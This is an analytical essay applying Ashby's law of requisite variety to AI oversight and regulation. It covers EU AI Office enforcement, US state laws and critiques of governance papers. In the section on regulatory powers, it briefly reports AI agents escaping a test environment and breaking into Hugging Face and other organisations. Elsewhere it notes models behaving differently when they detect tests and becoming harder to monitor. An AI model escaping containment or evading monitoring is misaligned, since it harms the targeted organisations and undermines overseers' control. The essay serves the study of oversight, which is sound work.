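The gap is only partly a lack of variety. A regulator can be short of legal powers, information, expertise or speed, and Ashby's law mainly concerns the first two. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has many powers over frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its main difficulty in 2026 was finding out what their models had done and which of its powers applied.

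### How large the gap is

The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A slightly earlier count in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 new posts in 2027, shared between the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. Even if the safety unit got all of them, it would have only about half the staff it probably needs.

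The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISSI has no permanent head. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

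OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars a year. At $5 billion a year, a developer would spend the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget in under 18 hours.

Regulators also depend on developers for access to the models and often for the computers to test them on. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure test environments to avoid relying on developers' own accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The British institute tests models under voluntary agreements and can't force a developer to hand one over.

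These figures show that regulators are much smaller than developers, but staff and money don't measure variety. Forty inspectors who can only issue the same warning have only one response. As with a board and its firm, most of what a developer's employees do doesn't threaten what the regulator is trying to protect. Applying Ashby's law requires knowing what the regulator can do about the events that matter, and whether it would know when to do it.

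### Four kinds of shortage

People often describe all of a regulator's weaknesses as a lack of "capacity", but the remedy depends on which one they mean.

**A regulator may have too few legal responses**, which is the shortage that Ashby's law describes most directly. If the British institute finds that a model is dangerous, it can warn the developer, advise ministers or publish its findings, but it can't order a recall. The AI Office can do much more. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* lists the powers it has had since 2 August 2026, which include demanding information and access to models, ordering safety measures, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

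**The European Commission has too little information.** In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that developers had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked the full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She also said that companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

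This limits what a duty to report can achieve. Suppose AI agents cause 100 incidents, the developer notices 60 of them, and it reports 30. Stricter enforcement could raise the number of reports to 60, but it could not reveal the 40 incidents the developer missed. To learn of those, the regulator would need the developer to monitor its agents better, or would need reports from others, such as the victims. Ashby's law covers this shortage of information too, because a regulator's responses reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as they depend on what is happening.

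**A regulator may have too little expertise.** It may have a complete report and every power it needs, and still not understand what the report means. In the extended form of the law, this is the regulator's ignorance of which action suits which disturbance. The law implies that this ignorance makes regulation less effective, but not how many engineers it would take to remove it. Hiring them is an ordinary matter of recruitment, which the AI Office has found hard. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, tportal reports, and Dagens PS reports that the EU's rigid pay scales can't compete with industry salaries.

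Part of the gap is a lack of speed. In Ashby's game, the regulator always replies before the outcome, however long it takes to choose a reply. Real regulators can reply too late. Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days after each new model is trained, so that people can check its safety. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about that summer's incidents on 6 November, 96 days after it gained its powers. If a model had finished training on the day the Commission gained those powers, even a 90-day pause would have ended six days before the Commission sent its questions.

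Faster procedures and more staff would help with speed, but a regulator also has to be willing to act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Donald Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law. Civil-society groups told the Commission that the AI Act's credibility depended on its using penalties where appropriate. A regulator that never dares to use a power has less effective variety than the statute suggests. An unused power can deter a company only while the company thinks the regulator might use it.

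### Many powers and an unclear case

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The AI Office had the power to demand information, order changes, restrict a model or impose a fine, but it was unclear whether the law allowed it to do so in these cases.

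The AI Act generally exempts testing that takes place before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that this exemption made it unclear how the Act applied to the Hugging Face breach. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' argument that the exemption puts such testing out of the Commission's reach. If they are right, the case is a row of Ashby's table in which none of the AI Office's responses works. Otherwise, the Office still has to work out which response does.

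The strongest power, a recall, would be of little use in such a case. A recall works whatever is wrong with the model, like the switch that turns off a grid of lamps. But a model that is still being tested isn't on the market, so a recall would not stop it from attacking anyone during a test.

Even when the law is clear, a long list of powers can be nearly useless to a regulator with poor information, like the earlier one that had 256 responses but a gauge with only four readings. If developers report only whether a fault is "minor" or "serious", and the regulator always answers each kind of report with the same order, it will use only two of its powers. Reports that identified the fault would help it more than another power would.

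### What the first information requests did

The AI Office began with formal requests for information, first sent on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked the developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

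According to Mondaq, the Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can run its own evaluation of the model. A request therefore first gives the Office more information and can later lead to stronger responses.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites but her publication had not verified. The November questions were more specific and covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.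 If those reports are correct, the information shortage could grow even if every developer answers honestly.

By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall over these incidents. That is too soon to call the law a failure, since Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow. But the Commission had shown only that it could request information, the easiest of its powers to use.

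### State laws and outside evaluators

American states are trying other remedies. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. This should get information to the state much sooner, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so the Act does less about the blind spot that Virkkunen described.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on annual audits, which bring in outside expertise and may find problems that a developer would rather not report. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as whether a company keeps proper records and whether its safety staff can delay a release, but they suit individual models less well. If a developer releases a new model every two months, five of the year's six models could reach the public between one audit and the next.

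Two California bills concern the people who check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. This could attract experts whom a state can't afford to employ. But if developers can choose their certifier, they have a reason to pick a lenient one, and the legal defence would strengthen that reason. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could make auditors' reports more trustworthy, but it wouldn't add a new way to respond to a dangerous model.

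Developers have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Hungary has proposed something similar for Europe (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and testing, which is when the summer's break-ins happened, and doesn't have to wait for a written reply. But an evaluator with no legal authority can't stop anything. The AI Office can stop a release, though it sees little of what happens beforehand. The two would work best together, and for that evaluators must be free to tell the Office what they find without asking the company first.

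### Making the developer prove its case

A regulator doesn't have to match a developer if it can make the developer do most of the work of showing that a product is safe. For example, a drug manufacturer has to run trials to test whether a new medicine is safe, and can't sell it until the regulator accepts the results.

Moving the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose developers want to release 20 models, of which two are dangerous, and the regulator can reach a firm and correct conclusion about 60 per cent of each kind. If the regulator must prove danger, the unclear models are released, including 0.8 dangerous ones on average. If developers must prove safety, the unclear models wait, so no dangerous model is released but about seven safe ones are held back. The regulator has the same staff, powers and information in both cases, and the only difference is the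 default for unclear models.

Waiting also gives the developers of those seven safe models a reason to produce better evidence. The same pressure can make developers answer questions. Suppose every developer has graded its model's risk from 1 (low) to 4 (high) and can withhold the grade but not lie about it. If the regulator assumes that a silent developer's risk is average, those with a 1 or a 2 will reveal their grades. Silence then suggests a 3 or a 4, so those with a 3 will reveal theirs too, and only those with a 4 will stay silent. This works only if developers know their own risks, a lie would be discovered and punished, and the regulator is willing to act on silence.

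EU law doesn't go this far for general-purpose models. Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This was her opinion, not a licensing rule. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, and the Commission must then decide whether they did so properly. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about evaluation results and computing power used.

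A regulator needs enough expertise to recognise a bad safety case, though checking one may take far less skill than writing one. The evidence for an AI model is also less settled than the evidence for a drug, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A rule that applies only at release does not address the risks of training and testing, so the burden of proof would have to apply earlier to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

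### Fines and liability

Liability also reduces what a regulator must know in advance. If a developer has to pay for the harm its agents cause, it has a reason to use its own knowledge to prevent that harm. Victims do much of the work of finding harm, as citizens do when they complain to Congress about an agency. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, says the Commission has neglected AI liability since the start of its term, and that other members have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act.

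A fine deters a developer more when the regulator is more likely to detect the violation, so better information can strengthen a penalty without any change to the law. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, which makes the maximum AI Act fine €600 million, and could save €100 million by skipping a safety measure. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI Office will find out, the expected fine is at most €60 million, so skipping the measure is cheaper. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected fine could be €300 million, which would make complying cheaper.

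Liability works least well for the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost many times its value. Payment also comes only after the harm, and someone has to trace the damage to a particular company, which may be difficult if AI agents from several developers were involved.

### Depending on the companies

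All these methods rely on information from developers, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. This can happen even without bribery. When a testing institute depends on companies to voluntarily give it access to their models, publishing embarrassing results may get it less access to the next model, so its staff have a reason to ask less probing questions.

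CAISSI shows how hard it can be to tell where such pressure comes from. It has stopped publishing its research on AI systems, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to La Nación. Critics worry that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. OpenAI has also called for more funding for the centre. More money might help the centre judge OpenAI's models better, but the centre would not be independent if it still needed the company's permission to test them.

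Private auditors can have the same problem when the developer pays them, just as Boeing paid the employees who certified parts of its aircraft for the FAA. The best protection is a source of information that the developer doesn't control. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. The Commission's own test environments would help for the same reason.

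### When more rules don't help

A rule that duplicates an existing one nominally increases a regulator's variety but not its control, just as a drink that no guest wanted gave Ashby's butler no additional useful response. A new rule helps if it covers a case for which the regulator had no good response, such as an attack by an unreleased model.

But overlapping laws can allow different responses. The AI Act's ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). The AI Act applies to the makers of the apps, and the Digital Services Act applies to the services where people find them.

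The Digital Services Act and the AI Act both cover ChatGPT. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the Digital Services Act should deal mainly with how people use the service and the AI Act with the underlying model. She sees the main remaining gap as institutional, and recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. If one team knows about a fault that only the other can correct, sharing that knowledge will help more than giving either team another power.

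New rules also take up regulators' time. The AI Office already had well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Suppose 40 people each work 220 days a year and a thorough investigation takes 400 days of staff time. They can complete 22 investigations a year. A new prohibition gives them more to investigate, but they can still complete only 22 unless they get more staff or simpler cases.

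## Which AI ethics and governance texts use the law loosely?

Several of the texts discussed here use the law loosely. A loose citation does little harm if the argument would stand without it, but a lot if the writer presents the law as proof.

### A test for appeals to the law

Three questions are usually enough to tell whether a writer is applying the law or only borrowing its name:

1. Does the writer name the disturbances, the responses and the acceptable outcomes?
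2. Does the writer show that different disturbances need different responses?
3. Does the conclusion follow from the bound, or from some other premise?

It also helps to take the law out and see how much of the argument is left.

Suppose a report on a power company's AI lists 12 kinds of fault that the AI can cause and shows that each needs a different repair. The control room can carry out only nine of those repairs, so the report concludes that at least three kinds of fault will go unrepaired. This argument passes the test, and a critic could challenge it by, for example, finding one repair that fixes two faults. A report that says only that AI is complex, so the control room needs more variety, fails at the first question and gives a critic nothing to check.

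### An inequality that cannot fail

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) relies on the law more heavily than the other texts discussed here. It proposes a scheme for companies that run fleets of AI agents, with a different discipline for each scale: control theory for a single agent, complex systems theory for interacting agents, cybernetics for the people who supervise them, and engineering operations for the whole fleet. In the part on cybernetics, it argues that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

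Their first formula is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent behaviour that needs regulating and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the information that the overseer's responses carry about the agents' behaviour. Responses can't carry more information than their own entropy, so the inequality is true of every overseer. If an overseer approves everything, for instance, the responses have no entropy and carry no information, and the formula reads 0 ≥ 0. A condition that even this overseer meets can't show that oversight fails.

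The formula also leaves out the outcomes, which are what Ashby's law limits. Suppose the overseer always gives the same response to the same behaviour, and different behaviours lead to different outcomes under any given response. The entropy of the outcomes is then at least H(A) − H(O). If the agents' behaviour has an entropy of 10 bits and the overseer's responses have 4, the outcomes have at least 6. A company could not then limit the outcomes to four, because four outcomes have an entropy of at most 2 bits.

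The second formula in *The CASE Framework* requires human variety, multiplied by a gain G from tools such as automated triage and summaries, to be at least as great as the agents' variety. This condition can fail, so it is more useful than the first. But Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate precisely in production. They still want companies to block deployment whenever there is a shortfall, and they suggest that auditors ask to see a "variety budget". A company that has to supply a number it can't measure precisely may well choose one that suits it.

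They expect unaided people to fall short because agents' variety grows combinatorially with the number of agents and tools, while human cognitive variety is fixed. Counting combinations makes the gap look larger than it is. If each of ten agents chooses among 16 actions, there are about a trillion combinations. An overseer with a stop switch for each agent has only 1,024 settings, but these are enough if stopping an agent prevents any harm it could do. With 20 agents and 20 switches, the overseer has about a million settings. The overseer's variety also grows combinatorially because it depends on the switches as well as the overseer's mind.

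Variety is a count of states, and treating human variety as a fixed property of the mind confuses that count with a judgement of intelligence. Writers make the reverse mistake when they assume that an AI must have more variety than its overseers because it is more intelligent.

No overseer could decide about 20 agents every second, though, so Telukunta and colleagues are probably right that large fleets need automated oversight. But the better argument for it is that people take in information slowly.

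They also describe a "zero-touch deployment paradox". The easier it is to deploy agents, the more agents a company will have, and the more interactions it will have to oversee. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. They conclude that a company should pay for oversight and deployment together, and report that when platforms of this kind made deployment easy, oversight became the bottleneck. This is sensible advice, but it comes from experience and doesn't depend on Ashby's law.

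Their evidence doesn't test the law either. They examined 62 documented failures of AI agents and found that weaknesses in human supervision played some part in 69 per cent. But they didn't measure the variety of the agents or the overseers, so they can't tell how often the overseers lacked a suitable response. A failure would also count as supervisory if the overseer had the right response but never saw the alert.

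Most of their practical recommendations do not depend on the law. For example, a company could, without calculating variety, send alerts straight to a responsible executive, set up ways to reverse an agent's actions, and hold quarterly drills in which staff practise shutting agents down and record how long it takes.

### Is a single audit the wrong kind of regulator?

Janssen (2026) is more careful in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. The paper mainly argues that a record of AI agents' actions can settle a legally relevant yes-or-no question of fact only if it classifies events in the legally relevant way and contains the relation that the question depends on. Suppose one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log can show that both did so, and that each action was permitted, without showing whether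 any confidential information reached the traders.

Janssen also uses requisite variety to argue that a single audit, if it is the only oversight, is the wrong kind of regulator for agents that choose their own course of action, because the audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", and in an appendix grades it as contestable and as supporting the main argument without being essential to it. Telukunta and colleagues cite the same argument from recent work without that caveat.

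The argument can pass the test if someone adds the missing details. Suppose an AI that buys a company's supplies can make one of four faults each week, each needing a different correction. Over 52 weeks there are 4⁵² possible sequences of faults, a variety of 104 bits. An auditor who comes once a year and chooses among 16 orders has a variety of 4 bits. If each week's result matters separately and the table has no repeats, the outcomes will still have a variety of at least 100 bits.

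If the details were different, one audit could be enough. An auditor in January could order the company to install a program with four rules, one for each fault, that would correct the AI every week. Janssen could reply that the audit would then no longer be the only form of oversight. But if every fault is an overpayment that suppliers will refund, an audit in December could correct them all without the program.

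Timing can also matter more than variety. A single audit is the wrong regulator for a harm such as a leak because it comes too late. If the AI reveals the company's secret bids in March, an auditor who arrives in December can't prevent it, however many different orders they can give.

The law better supports Janssen's point about records, because an overseer's responses help only as far as they depend on the disturbance. If the log looks the same whether or not confidential information reached the traders, an overseer who relies on it must respond the same way in both cases, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't change that.

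As Janssen says, however, the criterion doesn't depend on the law. The paper proposes an experiment that could prove the criterion wrong. One panel of experts would answer questions from a bare log, another from a log that also shows where information came from, and a third from a log that adds legal categories to that. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations between events, the criterion would be false or trivial. The paper reports no results yet.

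### From variety to complexity

Ashby's law is about how many responses a controller needs to counter the disturbances it faces. Some writers turn this into the much stronger claim that a controller must be as complex as the system it controls, which would mean that a circuit breaker has to be as complex as the grid of lamps it protects. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, by Carlos Gershenson, treats variety as a synonym of complexity and so arrives at a "law of requisite complexity".

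Gershenson's own definition of complexity shows that "complexity" and "variety" aren't synonyms. The paper measures "emergence" by Shannon's entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, treats "self-organization" as its opposite, and defines complexity as the product of the two. If self-organization is one minus emergence, two equally likely disturbances have an emergence of 1, a self-organization of 0, and therefore a complexity of 0. If the same two disturbances instead occur 89 and 11 per cent of the time, emergence and self-organization are both about 0.5, and complexity is 0.25, the highest possible value.

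The second pair of disturbances is less varied but more complex. In a table without repeats, Ashby's law requires at least 1 bit of response to hold the outcome constant for the first pair, and only half a bit for the second. The law of requisite complexity would require the more complex controller for the second pair and no complexity for the first, so it can't be a generalization of Ashby's law.

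The loose version of the law may still be a useful guide to design. Gershenson reports that traffic lights that adjust to nearby traffic performed close to the theoretical best at every traffic density, and fell furthest short where they were less complex than the traffic. This suggests that comparing complexities can help engineers find weak points. It doesn't show that every controller must be as complex as what it controls, and the traffic result would be just as interesting without the appeal to Ashby.

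A bank can cap an AI's spending without matching the system part for part. Reading the law as requiring such a match makes human oversight of AI look hopeless, because nobody could match a large system that way.

### From necessary to sufficient

A regulator needs enough responses to succeed, but it also needs other things, and Mick Ashby's *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020) tries to list them all. Its goal is something like a restaurant hygiene inspection, in which an inspector could certify that a system will reliably follow its society's laws and rules. It lists nine requirements: purpose, truth, variety, predictability, intelligence, influence, ethics, integrity and transparency. Mick Ashby claims that these are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be effective and ethical, and that the first six are enough for it to be effective.

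The paper says that people have often overstated the law's power, such as by claiming that whichever part of a system has the most variety will control it. For example, a politician with fewer arguments than a rival may still win by buying more advertising, which Mick Ashby calls an advantage in influence rather than variety.

The claim that the nine requirements are sufficient is harder to defend, and W. Ross Ashby's law can't support it. Suppose a medical AI faces ten diseases, has ten treatments and meets the other requirements, but none of its treatments works on the tenth disease. If ten treatments count as enough variety, the AI meets every requirement and still can't treat patients with that disease. If "enough variety" means having a treatment that works for every disease, the AI doesn't meet the requirement, but then the claim of sufficiency is nearly true by definition.

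Mick Ashby also writes effectiveness as the product of six scores between 0 and 1. If variety scores 0.1 and the other five score 0.9 each, the product is only about 0.06. The paper says that nobody can calculate meaningful scores and nobody needs to, because the formula is meant to show how the parts depend on one another. The formula is a good reminder that one very weak part can ruin a regulator, but that point doesn't depend on any theorem about ethics.

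ashby.info's *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics* goes much further and says that the theorem provides a strategy for avoiding domination by unethical superintelligent machines. People must build reliably ethical AI before they build superintelligence, which will "ensure" that the machines develop well. Building ethical AI first may be wise. But whether an AI would keep its ethics as it became more capable is one of the main questions in dispute, and a list of what an ethical regulator needs doesn't answer it.

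Mick Ashby and Telukunta and colleagues also disagree about whether tools can amplify variety. Mick Ashby calls the idea delusional, because an amplifier that adds no noise can't put out more variety than it takes in. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta and colleagues multiply human variety by a gain, which can be any factor the tools can achieve. W. Ross Ashby's account of amplification resolves the disagreement, because the extra selection comes from another source. If a company claims that its software multiplies its supervisors' variety by 100, the software is making most of the selections, and the company needs evidence that the software makes them well.

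Chin and colleagues make variety only one of four requirements for control, but they stretch the word to include physical power, reaction time and reach. A fire station an hour away from a town may have as many kinds of equipment as one five minutes away, so a count of responses wouldn't distinguish them. The broader meaning does, which makes it useful for planning, but nobody can put it into Ashby's inequality. Without the law, their requirement would be that people need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of their goals, which is true and is all their account of control needs.

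### From a limit to a recommendation

The law sets the minimum number of responses a regulator needs, but it is easy to mistake for advice to have as many as possible. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster did recommend, as a principle of ethics, always acting to increase the number of choices. Mick Ashby objects that a designer who kept adding types of engine to a crewed spacecraft would make it heavier, more expensive and more likely to fail.

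Collecting more information than the responses require is also wasteful. In *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, Berrisford (2019) imagines a government that records whether each citizen is rich or poor and communist or capitalist. It acts only when someone becomes a rich communist, by telling them to give away their money or become a capitalist. The government records four categories but needs only two, rich communists and everyone else.

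Other writers start from the limits of human regulation and recommend AI or more diverse groups. In *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) argues that governments have become too complex for people's "cognitive bandwidth", so people rely on biases and on automated tools that make matters worse. Atreides proposes that governments take advice from artificial general intelligence and that diverse groups of people and AI systems work together. The paper doesn't cite Ashby's law, but a reader who knows the law could easily take the argument for an application of it.

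The argument wouldn't pass the test even if Atreides cited the law. One example of excessive complexity is the 4,334-page United States tariff schedule, but a customs officer needs only the entries for the goods in front of them. Another is the Colorado River, where states have allocated 15 million acre-feet of water a year, more than the river carries. Anyone can see the problem by comparing those two numbers. The hard part is agreeing who will take less, and a cleverer adviser may not make that easier.

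Atreides also says that people can effectively reduce a system's complexity only while they can fully understand it. A spending cap on an AI is a counter-example. The recommendation therefore depends on other premises, for example that the AI's advice would be less biased than people's and that governments could tell good advice from bad. Atreides is chief operating officer of AGI Laboratory, which is developing the kind of system the paper recommends, so readers have an extra reason to ask for evidence.

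Diversity helps a regulator if it adds useful responses or information. People rejected by a hiring system may notice a fault its developers missed. But ten advisers from ten countries who can only vote yes or no on a proposal have the same two collective responses as ten advisers from one town. Anyone who recommends diversity on the basis of the law has to say what the new members would notice or do that the old ones couldn't.

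People may also deserve a say in decisions that affect them, even if they add no variety. Fischer's reasons for accepting Glanville's advice against strict control are likewise purely ethical.

### When loose use is legitimate

The best defence of loose use is that the law helps people find missing responses. A hospital about to introduce an AI can list everything the AI might do wrong and write down what the staff would do in each case. Any case without a response needs attention. The staff can do this without measuring anything in bits or proving anything.

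Berrisford complains that applying the law to institutions and whole nations is "more art than science", partly because variety depends on what the regulator is for. A thermostat that can only turn a heater on or off needs to distinguish two states, and changing the scale from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't give it more to control. People who want to regulate a society may not agree on which variables matter. Berrisford adds that the law works best when one regulator acts on one system, whereas a child's parents and teachers may try to influence the child in conflicting ways. A developer, a customer and a government may similarly all try to influence the same AI system.

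Berrisford still thinks there is something useful in the law, and art can be good enough for finding problems. Mick Ashby (2020), in *How to Apply the Ethical Regulator Theorem to Crises*, proposes using the nine requirements to look for the root causes of a crisis and judge proposed remedies. This is much safer than using the list to certify a system as ethical. Even if the list is incomplete, an investigator who works through it may notice that nobody had checked whether officials could hide their mistakes, and can then look for evidence.

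Using the law as a heuristic is legitimate when it leads to a claim people can check. "Our oversight lacks requisite variety" can't be checked until someone names the missing response, for example by saying "We have no way to stop the AI if it copies itself to another company's servers." An engineer can confirm that or point to a way to stop the AI. A heuristic can't justify concluding that oversight is impossible or that a company has met its legal duties. Those conclusions need the full table or other evidence.

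People who use the law this way should also ask whether one response can cover several cases, or they will add responses they don't need. Suppose the hospital's list has 30 possible faults and the staff have no response to four of them. Three corrupt patients' records, and restoring the previous night's backup would fix all three. The fourth sends records to the wrong clinic, which no backup can undo, so the hospital would do better to stop the AI from sending records at all.
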